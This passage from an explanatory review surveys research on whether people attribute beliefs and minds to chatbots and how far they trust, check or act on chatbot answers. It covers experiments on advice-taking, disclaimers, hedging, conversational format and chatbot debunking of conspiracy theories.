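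The larger problem is that experience and belief are different things, so Colombatto and Fleming's two-thirds figure does not show that people think ChatGPT believes what it says. Shevlin points out that psychologists routinely speak of unconscious attitudes and motives, and explain the behavior of insects without assuming that insects are conscious. People also seem to judge consciousness by cues that have little to do with knowledge. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which perceived consciousness in chatbot dialogue depended less on apparent knowledge than on self-reflection and emotional expression. The user with the medicines might rate a chatbot at 60 because it talked movingly about itself and still think it makes up half of what it says about drugs, or rate it at 1 and think it has the facts about her pills.

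The link between using chatbots and seeing minds in them is also uncertain. Talking to ChatGPT may lead people to see a mind in it, but people who readily see minds in machines may also use it more. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) cites an experiment that supports the first explanation: reading as few as three answers led people to attribute more mental capacities to the system. But the paper's own survey of 410 Americans, from the summer of 2024, found no reliable relation between consciousness ratings and how often people used chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude. Ratings did rise with the use of "social AI", meaning companion apps such as Replika. In that sample, 57% gave a consciousness rating above 1, and half of all participants gave a rating of 6 or lower.

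### Knowing things without holding beliefs

Some researchers have asked about belief and knowledge as well as consciousness. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 470 American adults without expertise in AI to rate how capable language models are of 40 things, ranging from "doing computations" to "getting hungry", on a scale from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable").

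The researchers then used factor analysis to group items that people tended to rate alike. "Knowing things" fell into a group they called cognitive, which averaged 4.6. "Holding beliefs" and "having intentions" fell into a group they called emotional, which averaged 1.75. Physiological capacities averaged 1.1, close to the lowest possible score.

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues gave a shorter list to 604 new participants:

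| Group | Items | Average rating (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive | Reasoning about things, doing computations, knowing things, remembering things, having intelligence | 5.2 |
| Emotional | Having free will, having thoughts, having intentions, holding beliefs, being self-aware | 2.2 |

These are averages for whole groups, so the rating for "holding beliefs" alone may be somewhat higher or lower than 2.2. Still, the groups differ by three points on a seven-point scale.

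On most philosophical accounts, anyone who knows something also believes it, so it is odd for people to credit a system with knowledge but deny it beliefs. Most likely, they use the words loosely. "Knowing things" may just mean having correct information stored, as a phone knows its owner's address, while "holding beliefs" suggests convictions, such as religious or political ones. *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, an earlier version of the first study by Chen, Kim and colleagues, sorted the items by categories from older research, which put "holding beliefs" with "telling right from wrong" and "experiencing pride". A participant could deny that a chatbot has convictions and still think that it takes Paris to be the capital of France, which is all the belief that a sincere answer about Paris requires.

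If participants meant belief in the ordinary sense, the low ratings are evidence that most people do not take a chatbot's answers as its own sincere claims. The ratings would also limit what Kneer's experiment on lying shows about chatbots, because his story told participants that the robot had thoughts and knowledge. Chen and colleagues asked about real language models without such a story, and their participants gave low ratings to the group of items that includes thoughts, intentions and beliefs. Lying requires contradicting one's own belief and intending to deceive, so people may be less willing to call a real chatbot a liar. They could still take its answers as the company's claims.

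### How a description changes the attributed mind

People's ratings depend partly on what they have just heard about the technology. Before answering, three quarters of the 470 participants watched one of three videos, each about five minutes long, and the rest watched none. One video presented language models as machines that predict the next word, another as tools for tasks such as summarizing text, and the third as companions. The third video compared conversations with them to "talking to a close friend who truly cares about you".

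The companion video raised average ratings of cognitive capacities to 5.0, compared with 4.5 in the other groups, and of emotional capacities to 2.15, compared with 1.6. Physiological ratings did not change, so viewers were not simply rating everything higher. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, and it appeared again in the new 2025 sample. Viewers may still have inferred the video's general message and answered to match it.

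Viewers of the companion video attributed more of a mind to chatbots than viewers of the tool video did, but they rated their trust in the outputs lower, at 4.3 out of 7 compared with 4.8. This may be because a useful tool sounds more accurate than a caring friend.

Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What It Says* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers including Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab had 300 people talk with a chatbot for 10 to 30 minutes and judge it as a source of mental health support. Beforehand, the researchers told some participants that the chatbot had been trained to have empathy, others that it was manipulative and would act nice to sell a service, and the rest that it had no motives and merely completed text. All three groups used the same chatbot, but most people in each group reported an experience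 that matched what they had been told.

The three descriptions roughly correspond to a sincere speaker, an insincere speaker and no speaker at all. The experiment shows that a sentence or two of description beforehand can affect how people experience a chatbot. But participants rated how good the support was, so their answers do not show whether they thought the program had claimed anything. Someone who expected manipulation may still have treated the program as a speaker, though a dishonest one.

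The conversations also differed. Half the participants talked to a chatbot that used GPT-3, an early large language model, and half to a version of ELIZA. Participants' expectations had an effect only with GPT-3. Pataranutaporn explains this as a feedback loop, in which people who expect a caring program write more warmly and the model replies in kind. If he is right, participants were partly reporting real differences in what the chatbot wrote. Alternatively, participants may have stopped believing that ELIZA was empathetic or cunning after ten minutes of its replies.

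### Attributed minds and taking advice

If people accept a chatbot's answer because they take its word for it, those who see more of a mind in it might accept more of its answers. Colombatto and colleagues tested this in a 2024 study. Participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer labeled as ChatGPT's, and could then switch. When the advice contradicted them, they switched 58% of the time on average. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right only 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers.

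In a separate part of the study, participants rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and 20 other mental states, ten related to intelligence and ten to experience.

| What participants attributed | Average rating | Relation to switching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence (such as knowing, memory, reasoning) | 59 | Positive: 0.31 percentage points more switching per rating point |
| Experience (such as fear, happiness, guilt) | 12 | Negative: 1.04 percentage points less switching per rating point |
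| Consciousness (a single question) | 22 | Close to none: a correlation of −0.10 |

The figures for intelligence and experience cannot be compared directly because they come from one regression that also includes an interaction between the two. Colombatto and colleagues describe the relation with intelligence as strong and the one with experience as weak. But in an exploratory analysis of individual choices, the two coefficients were almost equal in size and opposite in sign, at 0.44 and −0.45. Experience may therefore matter more than "weak" suggests.

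The result for consciousness was unclear with the planned 200 participants, so the researchers preregistered an extension to a maximum of 500, of whom 410 passed their checks. Even then, they could not tell whether there was a slight negative correlation or none. They could largely rule out a positive correlation, because the data were about fifty times as likely with no correlation as with a positive one.

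So people can accept a chatbot's answer about the population of Colombia without seeing it as conscious. Their acceptance depends more on whether they think it is intelligent. That fits the claim reading, since people don't take the word of a speaker who seems ignorant, but it fits the text-to-check reading equally well. A driver who thinks highly of her navigation system's "memory" and "planning" will follow it more often without thinking that it has sincerely told her anything. The published analysis does not separate "knowing" from the other nine intelligence items.

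The negative relation with experience is harder to explain. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional AI to be volatile or biased, and therefore less reliable about facts. They add that the pattern might differ for advice about relationships or mental health, where a capacity for emotion could seem more relevant.

People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT also said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, but they did not follow it more. A questionnaire alone would have wrongly suggested that they did. Stated trust was still related to behavior, since people who said they trusted ChatGPT did switch more often.

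These are correlations, and some other trait might explain them. Chen and colleagues' second study comes closer to a causal test because it randomly assigned which video each of the 604 participants watched. Participants also read answers from a fictitious system called Theta to eight difficult factual questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then answered the questions themselves. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves.

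The companion video again led people to attribute greater mental capacities to language models, but it did not make them agree with Theta more. Agreement was between 74% and 77% in every group, including people who had watched no video. This is some evidence that attributing more of a mind to a chatbot does not by itself lead people to accept its answers. The evidence is limited because the video had shifted attributions by only about half a point in the first study, and a small effect on agreement would be easy to miss. The agreement measure also counts people who would have given the same answer without reading Theta's.

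The machine video did lower agreement when Theta contradicted itself. Participants who had watched it agreed with 87% of the consistent answers and 57% of the inconsistent ones, compared with 85% and 62% for participants overall. People who have just heard that a model only predicts words may read its output more critically, which would fit the text-to-check reading. But people also distrust a witness who contradicts himself, and every group relied less on the inconsistent answers.

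Working with Theta in turn affected the mental capacities people attributed to language models. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated language models after answering the questions put their cognitive capacities at 5.4, compared with 5.8 among those who rated them beforehand. Cognitive ratings dropped similarly among viewers of the tool video, but ratings of emotional capacities did not fall. People seem to revise their view of what a chatbot knows when it performs badly, as they would with an unreliable expert or an unreliable gauge.

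### Literal and figurative attribution

People may not mean these ratings literally. Someone may say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold without believing that it has thoughts. If people talk about chatbots in the same way, even a survey in which everyone agreed that chatbots hold beliefs would not show that people think chatbots are sincere.

Shevlin calls such attributions "ironic" and contrasts them with "unironic" ones, which people mean literally and would stand by on reflection. He warns that the line between them is not always clear. Many users of companion apps are probably somewhat playful when they attribute mental states to chatbots, and some may not know how seriously they mean what they say.

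Much attribution appears to be loose or figurative. Scott et al. (2023) surveyed 100 people and found that many perceived a degree of consciousness in GPT-3, in a voice chatbot and in a robot vacuum cleaner. Some may have believed that a vacuum cleaner has experiences, but it is at least as likely that they stretched the word "consciousness" to cover anything that senses its surroundings and reacts. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems do not have them.

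In Chen and colleagues' earlier analysis, people who had just heard in the machine video that language models simply predict the next word rated them at 4.54 on the "mind" items, which include knowing things. People who had watched no video rated them at 4.58. The similar ratings hint that participants meant only that the system has a lot of correct information. If they had meant knowledge in the full sense, the video should have led some of them to lower their ratings. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a person could also think that a system comes to know things by predicting words well enough.

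Figurative attribution can help people predict what a chatbot will say. Shevlin notes that one can guess ChatGPT's response to a prompt by thinking of it as a helpful and honest assistant with beliefs and goals to match. The user with the medicines can predict that it will advise her to see a doctor because it "wants" to be careful. Her prediction may well be right whether or not she thinks the system wants anything.

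People's denials that chatbots have beliefs can also mislead. Asking whether a language model can hold beliefs leads people to think about the technology, and someone who gives a low rating might still treat the chatbot as having beliefs during a conversation. Someone playing make-believe would likewise say that the game wasn't real if asked about it. The low ratings for belief are therefore compatible with both the pretense reading and the text-to-check reading.

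What people will risk for an attribution is better evidence that they mean it literally than a rating is. Shevlin regards Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said that LaMDA was sentient, as a fairly clear literal believer, because he sought a lawyer for the system and lost his job. Few users face such a choice, but researchers can make figurative answers easier to spot. Turri's answer options for human speakers suggest a way to do this. They separated what a speaker "actually should" say from what he "only thinks he should" say. A study of chatbots could similarly offer "believes that the medicines are safe together" and "only talks as if it believed that", and ask the same about a pharmacist and a thermostat. The answers about the thermostat would show how many people choose the literal option even for a device that plainly has no beliefs.

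Shevlin doubts that users can keep up a figurative attitude for long toward systems that companies have designed to seem human. If he is right, some people who start out saying playfully that a chatbot thinks something will end up meaning it. The higher consciousness ratings among frequent users of companion apps are consistent with this change. But the same pattern would appear if the apps attracted people who already saw minds in machines, and surveying each person only once cannot show which explanation is correct.

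## Experiments on whether people believe what chatbots tell them

A user who denies that a chatbot has beliefs may still believe what it tells her about her medicines. Researchers can measure whether people believe a chatbot without asking whether they think it has a mind. They show people a chatbot's answer and see whether they change their own answer, or ask how likely the chatbot's is to be right. These experiments measure fairly well how much people believe chatbots, but they provide much less evidence about why, and the three readings differ mainly on that question.

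### Weight of advice

When answers are numbers, the usual score is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a museum visitor guesses that there are 40 people in the building, gets advice that there are 60, and settles on 55. Her estimate moved 15 of a possible 20, so the weight she gave the advice is 15/20, or 0.75. It would be 0 if she had kept her guess and 1 if she had adopted the advice.

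The weight is 0.75 whether the advice came from a guide or from an electronic counter at the door. The visitor may think the guide is honest and usually knows, which is testimonial trust with some reservations, or that the counter is usually right but misses a few people, which is reliance on an instrument. In both cases, she has to judge how accurate the advice is compared with her own guess. If the two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight for the advice is the variance of her own errors divided by the sum of both variances. A weight of 0.75 is therefore right for someone whose own guesses have three times the error variance of the advice. The calculation is the same whether or not anyone vouched for the number, and a visitor who was only playing along with a talking museum robot could also end up at 55.

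The score is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first answer, because a small change of mind then produces a huge ratio. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, therefore leaves out advice within five units of the first forecast and cuts weights off at 0 and 1. The average weight was 0.38 for an "enterprise" AI, 0.41 for a "personal" AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A different estimation method gave the human expert a weight of 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.71, so the small gaps between the three sources are weak evidence of a real difference.

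When answers are not numbers, researchers count how often people switch to the advised answer or how often their final answers agree with it. Colombatto and colleagues counted switches on questions about country populations.

Trust ratings are a poor substitute for any of these scores. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants chatted with a language model or a human adviser before deciding on a donation. They rated the language models as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, yet donations did not differ between those advised by a language model, those advised by a human and those with no adviser. A high trust rating therefore need not come with any change in what people do. The result doesn't show that people secretly discount what chatbots tell them, because human advice did not change donations either, and how much to give is not a factual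 question.

### Disclaimers

ChatGPT's interface has displayed the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Such a disclaimer is meant to get users to treat the chatbot's statements as text to check rather than as sincere claims.

Researchers in Germany tested the effect of a disclaimer in October 2023. They asked 508 adults to imagine a friend who wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, and showed them a conversation between a user and a chatbot called ChatAI. Everything ChatAI wrote about the nanoparticles was correct. Some participants, chosen at random, also read a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that there might be problems with quality. Everyone then rated the information's credibility and the chatbot's trustworthiness and objectivity on seven-point scales.

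The disclaimer made no reliable difference to credibility or trustworthiness ratings. The effect sizes (Cohen's f) were 0.06 and 0.07, and the researchers had decided in advance that anything below 0.15 was too small to matter. Objectivity ratings fell slightly, but that effect was also below the threshold. Participants' general attitude toward chatbots was much more closely related to their credibility ratings than the disclaimer was, at 0.51.

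The disclaimer may have had no significant effect because many participants did not take it in. Fifty-five percent failed a check on what they had read about the chatbot's data sources. But the disclaimer also had no significant effect among those who passed, so inattention is probably not the only reason.

The result has more than one possible explanation. Some participants may have already seen the answer as text to check, so the disclaimer would have added little. Others could have seen the answer as a claim even after reading the disclaimer, since a pharmacist who admits that she sometimes makes mistakes is still telling her customer that the pills are safe together. The test also used a warning about data quality, whereas ChatGPT displays an instruction to check its answers.

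Credibility ratings may be the wrong measure of a disclaimer's effect, because a person can find an answer highly credible and still look it up when the stakes are high. Disclaimers are meant to encourage people to check answers, so experiments in which people can pay to check a fact come closer to measuring that effect. The German researchers asked participants how they would handle the information but left those answers out of the published analysis.

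In February 2024, the researchers gave the same information to 1,059 new participants, this time without testing a disclaimer. Some thought it came from ChatAI and others from a human scientist. The researchers expected people to trust the chatbot more, reasoning that machines seem free of bias. Instead, participants rated the scientist as more objective and more trustworthy (5.64 compared with 5.11), and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 compared with 4.96).

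ChatAI scored 5.11 on the trustworthiness scale, which covers integrity and goodwill as well as expertise. But any participant who thought of ChatAI as a text generator still had to choose a number, and had no way to indicate that questions about its integrity made no sense to her. The score therefore doesn't necessarily show that people regard a chatbot as a fairly honest speaker.

### "I'm not sure"

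Developers can also put the warning into the answer itself. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. For one group, half the answers came with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". Another group saw impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...", and a third saw no hedges.

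People who saw the first-person hedges were less confident in the system's answers, agreed with them less often and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggests that they did better because they followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some. The impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues point out that agreement does not measure reliance directly, because a participant might have reached the same answer alone. They could not use weight of advice, since they did not expect people to be able to answer the questions unaided. Comparing the groups solves much of this problem, because participants in every group should be about equally likely to reach the same answer alone.

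"I'm not sure" and "There is uncertainty" may not differ in their effects, because a significant result for one and a nonsignificant result for the other do not establish a difference between them. If they do differ, the word "I" could be the reason, since users who take the system as a speaker may think "I'm not sure" weakens its claim, while an impersonal phrase leaves the speaker out. But the difference could also come from what the phrases mean. "There is uncertainty" can suggest that doctors disagree, in which case the system might be reporting the best available view, whereas "I'm not sure" suggests that this answer may be wrong. A user who treated the system as an instrument would want to know that too, just as she would want to know that a bathroom scale had a low battery.

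*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well users can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers calculated each model's confidence in each answer from the probabilities it assigned to possible words. Participants, who could not see this number, read the question and the model's explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

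When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the models' own confidence was higher for the correct answer about 75% of the time for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 78% for a version of GPT-4o. Participants' confidence was higher for the correct answer 59% or 60% of the time with every model, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Participants also overestimated the accuracy of the two older models. This overestimate may partly reflect the choice of questions, since the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its questions right and PaLM 2 got 50%, so a user accustomed to easier questions would expect better.

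In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step up in stated certainty raised participants' confidence in the answers. Longer explanations also raised it, but did not help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then simulated a chatbot that hedges accurately by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's actual confidence. In this subset, participants' confidence was closer to the answers' actual accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

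Users therefore pay attention to how sure a chatbot sounds, as they would with a person. But participants had little else to go on, however they interpreted the model's answers. The multiple-choice questions were too hard for most people without special training, and the researchers told participants not to look up the short-answer questions, so even those inclined to check the model's answers could not. Participants' own multiple-choice answers matched the model's 82% of the time, but they had so little means of checking that this shows little about what they thought the model was doing. When their answers differed from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

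### The same words as a conversation or an article

If people believe chatbots partly because they see them as speakers, they should find the same text more convincing in a conversation than in an encyclopedia entry. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments with 1,222 people. Participants saw ChatGPT type out information about general-knowledge topics, heard Amazon's Alexa read it aloud, or read it on a Wikipedia page. The wording was the same in all three cases, and the texts on half the topics contained errors or contradictions.

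In both experiments, people noticed less of a difference between accurate and inaccurate information when they heard it from the voice assistant than when they read it as an encyclopedia entry. The evidence for the typed chatbot is weaker, because its disadvantage compared with the encyclopedia was statistically significant only in the second experiment. In that experiment, some participants were given an unnamed chatbot, voice assistant or encyclopedia instead of a famous brand, and the results were much the same.

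Anderl and colleagues suggest that conversation leads people to apply the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quality, which is roughly that speakers try to say what is true. On this account, users give chatbots the benefit of the doubt because they take their claims to be sincere. The experiments provide some support. Participants had a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being when the information came from a chatbot or voice assistant, and those with a stronger sense of this rated the information as more credible. But that sense averaged only about 3.6 out of 7 for the typed chatbot, and the researchers did not ask participants whether they thought the chatbot was trying to be truthful.

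Wikipedia has human writers, and readers may well take its articles as claims by those writers, so the comparison is also not between a claim and raw text. If conversation makes a text more believable, it may do so by making people trust one apparent speaker more than another, or simply by making them read less critically.

A later experiment with 405 people in Poland added a discussion forum, where people are clearly addressing other people. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, presented two true and two false health texts as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. One false text promoted drinking urine as a treatment, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Participants rated credibility from 1 to 5.

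| Format | True texts | False texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

The format made no significant difference to how credible participants found the true texts. They rated the false texts as more credible in the conversation than in the article, and most credible in the forum post. Their average ratings for the false texts were still below the midpoint of 3, so they leaned toward disbelief. The order of the formats would make sense if people were more accepting of text that resembled one person talking to another, but the formats also differed in other ways, since the article had a photograph and the forum post had a username that suggested medical expertise.

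### Arguments and trust in the arguer

All of this concerns answers that people can't easily judge for themselves. Chatbots also give reasons, and a user can accept a reason without taking the chatbot's word for the conclusion. If the chatbot tells the woman with two medicines that both contain the same painkiller and that the doses add up, she can read the boxes and see the danger herself.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether it matters who people think is arguing with them. They asked 955 people to describe either a conspiracy theory they believed or some other belief that most experts reject. Each person then had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief using facts and evidence. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to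 an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a humanlike style.

Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, or 11.8% of its starting level. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports a drop of about 12 percentage points, but 12% is the relative drop. Confidence in the other beliefs fell by 5 points, or 6%. Neither the label nor the writing style made a significant difference, and a statistical model without either factor fit the data far better than one that included them.

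The researchers never said outright that the expert was human. In comments at the end, 45% of the people in that group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Boissin and colleagues conclude that the persuasion comes from the facts and evidence rather than from what people think of the messenger. This is good evidence that a chatbot can change someone's mind even if she does not regard it as a speaker whose word she can take. A participant could have treated the whole exchange as machine-generated text, found the argument sound and become less confident in the theory. Belief change after a chatbot conversation is therefore not evidence for the claim reading.

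The experiment doesn't rule out that trust played a part. In a short conversation, people usually have to accept some of an argument's premises on trust. The woman can check the boxes for a shared painkiller, but if the chatbot says that one drug blocks the enzyme that breaks down the other, she has to trust it or look it up. The two labels could have worked equally well because participants didn't need to trust the source, or because they trusted an AI and an expert about equally. Boissin told Dolan that source effects may still matter in other settings.

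Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, studied 554 people who discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 or, in a control group, chatted about an unrelated topic. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a human. The supposed human was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, so the larger drop did not come from claiming medical expertise. Participants also saw the "human" as more neutral, which statistically accounted for much of the difference.

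Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people may be warier of AI when the subject is their own health, and that attitudes toward chatbots may have worsened since the earlier experiment. Their procedure may also have contributed, because they excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, and those who remained in that group may have been unusually easy to persuade. The researchers found no difference in age, education or initial belief between the people they excluded and those they kept, but they did not measure gullibility.

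*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) shows more directly how much a chatbot's persuasiveness depends on its credibility. In the study, 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, some read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored sources aligned with the party they opposed. A stronger version added a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party.

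Among people who saw no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points (23% less) among those who saw the milder warning and by 0.86 points (28% less) among those who saw the stronger one, which said the chatbot was biased against their side.

Some of the persuasion that survived the warning may also have depended on trust rather than reasons, because people may have doubted the warning or kept trusting the chatbot on points that seemed unpolitical. The 28% that was lost doesn't show whether users saw the chatbot as a speaker or an instrument, since they would discount a biased speaker and a badly calibrated instrument alike. If participants had taken the answers as OpenAI's claims, the photograph of Altman might have been expected to reduce persuasion further, but the two warnings had similar effects.

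In the transcripts, people who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, and showed little sign of simply dismissing the chatbot. This is some evidence that they took its statements as sincere claims, since people usually argue with someone who asserts something they reject. But the chatbot had been instructed to change their minds, so disagreeing was natural even if they were only playing along.

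An experiment would need to vary both the evidence and the source to separate the effect of reasons from the effect of trust. Some participants would read only "experts have investigated this, and it is false", while others would also read the evidence. Each message would be labelled as coming from a chatbot or a named human. If the label mattered only when the evidence was missing, that would show that people take the source's word when they have no evidence and judge the reasons when they do.

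### The Oslo experiment

In *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, Yuan, Allott and Kissine, a team at the University of Oslo, ask whether people evaluate a chatbot's answers in the same way as a human's. They start from the idea that understanding a statement normally involves working out what the speaker intends to communicate. Chatbots produce fluent answers without such intentions. To study the question, the team has designed an experiment that separates the identity of a source from its accuracy.

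Participants first judge short general-knowledge statements as true or false and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They see each statement again with two conflicting responses, one from a generative AI and one from a human. They choose which source they agree with and rate their confidence again. One group learns that the AI is more accurate, another that the human is more accurate, and a third gets no information about accuracy. Participants count as having revised a belief if they side with the source that contradicts their first answer.

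The useful comparison is between the first two groups. Suppose 80% side with the AI when it is the more accurate source, and 80% side with the human when the human is. Then people are judging by accuracy, and it makes no difference to them whether the answer came from an AI or a human. If the figures were 65% for the AI and 85% for the human, people would be giving the human extra credit that accuracy cannot explain, perhaps because they feel that a person can take responsibility for an answer in a way that a chatbot cannot.

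The text-to-check reading predicts that a stated record of accuracy will matter a great deal. But equal figures would not prove it, because people also judge speakers by how often they are right. Unequal figures could reflect a general dislike of machine advice, which Yuan and colleagues call algorithm aversion, and which might extend to a simple calculator. The experiment needs the same kind of control as the airport-gate study, such as an automated reference database with the same stated accuracy.

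The researchers draw on a theory that people judge a source by its honesty as well as its competence, but their experiments vary only competence. They could also tell participants that a source's errors are either deliberate or accidental, while keeping the error rate the same. Users who take a chatbot's answers as sincere claims should care whether its errors are deliberate, but so might users who suspect the manufacturer of rigging it, as a driver might suspect that a fuel gauge was rigged.

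Yuan and colleagues report a preliminary experiment in which 100 people judged the statements without any advice. They used it to choose 28 statements that were neither too easy nor too hard. They plan to recruit 180 people for the main experiment and have not yet reported any results from it.

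## What people say about checking answers and what they do

In several of the experiments on belief, participants had no good way to look up the facts. At home or at work people usually can, so we might expect those who say that chatbot answers need checking to check them. If someone says this and then acts on the answers without checking, she endorses the text-to-check reading but may be acting on the claim reading. The evidence on what people say comes from surveys, and the evidence on what they do comes from browsing records, conversation logs and experiments with money at stake, which usually cover different people from the surveys.

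### What people report

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The fieldwork took place between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). The researchers asked people "How willing are you to trust" various kinds of AI. For generative AI, which includes chatbots, 44% were at least somewhat willing, 37% were unwilling and 19% were neither.

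These answers show little about how people interpret a chatbot's statements. The researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to a system because one expects it to work well, which would also cover trust in a cash machine. They count both relying on a system's output and sharing personal data with it as trust. Someone who believed everything a chatbot told her but wouldn't give it her medical history might therefore be rated as only moderately trusting.

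In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43% in two years. The team thinks people became more careful as they learned what the systems can and can't do.

The survey also asked employees who use AI at work whether they check its output. A little over half said they verify its accuracy most of the time or always before using it. Yet 66% of respondents said they had relied on output without evaluating it (24% rarely and 42% at least sometimes). These answers are consistent, since a person who usually checks can skip it on a busy day. In addition, 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Employees who trusted AI more also reported engaging with it less critically, as one would expect whether they saw it as a trustworthy speaker or as a dependable tool.

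The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* covers the AI-written answers that now appear above many search results. In the six countries surveyed, 54% of people had seen one in the past week. Half of those who see these answers trust them. A third said they consistently click through to the source links, and 28% said they rarely or never do. Many said they check answers about health or politics against traditional sources.

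People don't always click on a source to check the answer, however. PPC Land's *Public trust in AI generated news remains low despite rising usage* reports that 46% of people who trusted the AI answers clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. If people clicked mainly because they had doubts, the distrustful group should have clicked more. Perhaps people who trust the answer want to read more about the subject, while people who distrust it skip both the answer and its links.

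The Reuters Institute's later Digital News Report 2026 found that people who get news from chatbots click through much less often. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 44% of active users trust AI-generated news, but only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. The difference between 4% and a third may be because a search page is full of links while a chatbot's reply seems complete, or because the two surveys worded the question differently.

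### Browsing records and conversation logs

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examined the browsing of 900 US adults who agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. They clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

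The Reuters Institute counted people and Pew counted visits, so the one third and the 1% can't be compared directly. If a third of users do all the clicking and everyone sees the same number of summaries, an overall rate of 1% means that this third opened a source for 3% of the summaries they saw, which few people would call consistent. If they also had ordinary search results in mind when they answered the survey, the overall rate would be 9% and theirs would be 27%, which is easier to square with what they said. The studies also differ in the countries they covered, and Pew recorded at most three sources per summary, so it missed some clicks. People probably do overstate how often they open sources, but these two studies can't show by how much.

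Pew's figures also don't show that AI summaries make people check less. Google produced a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a shop's name probably wants its website and will click on it, while someone who asks when the clocks go back needs only the date and would often click on nothing, with or without a summary. She may have taken Google's word for the date, or she may have read it off the page as she would off a calendar.

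The best figures on chatbots themselves come from a developer, Anthropic. *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analyzed 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026. An Anthropic model classified each conversation for 11 behaviors that the company regards as signs of skilled use. Users checked facts in 8.7% of the conversations and questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%.

Many conversations with Claude contain no factual claim worth checking, such as one about the wording of a wedding invitation, and users have no reason to question reasoning that holds up. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that users let more than 90% of Claude's claims pass. Measuring how critical users are would require knowing what share of doubtful answers they questioned. The sample also includes only conversations with several exchanges, which leaves out people who ask one question, read the answer and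 leave.

Users checked facts less often when Claude was producing something for them, such as a document or code (5.5%, compared with 9.2% in other conversations). They also questioned its reasoning less often (13%, compared with 16.2%), although they gave more detailed instructions. Anthropic suggests that users may check less because a polished product looks finished, but also that they may check it in ways the company cannot see, such as running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

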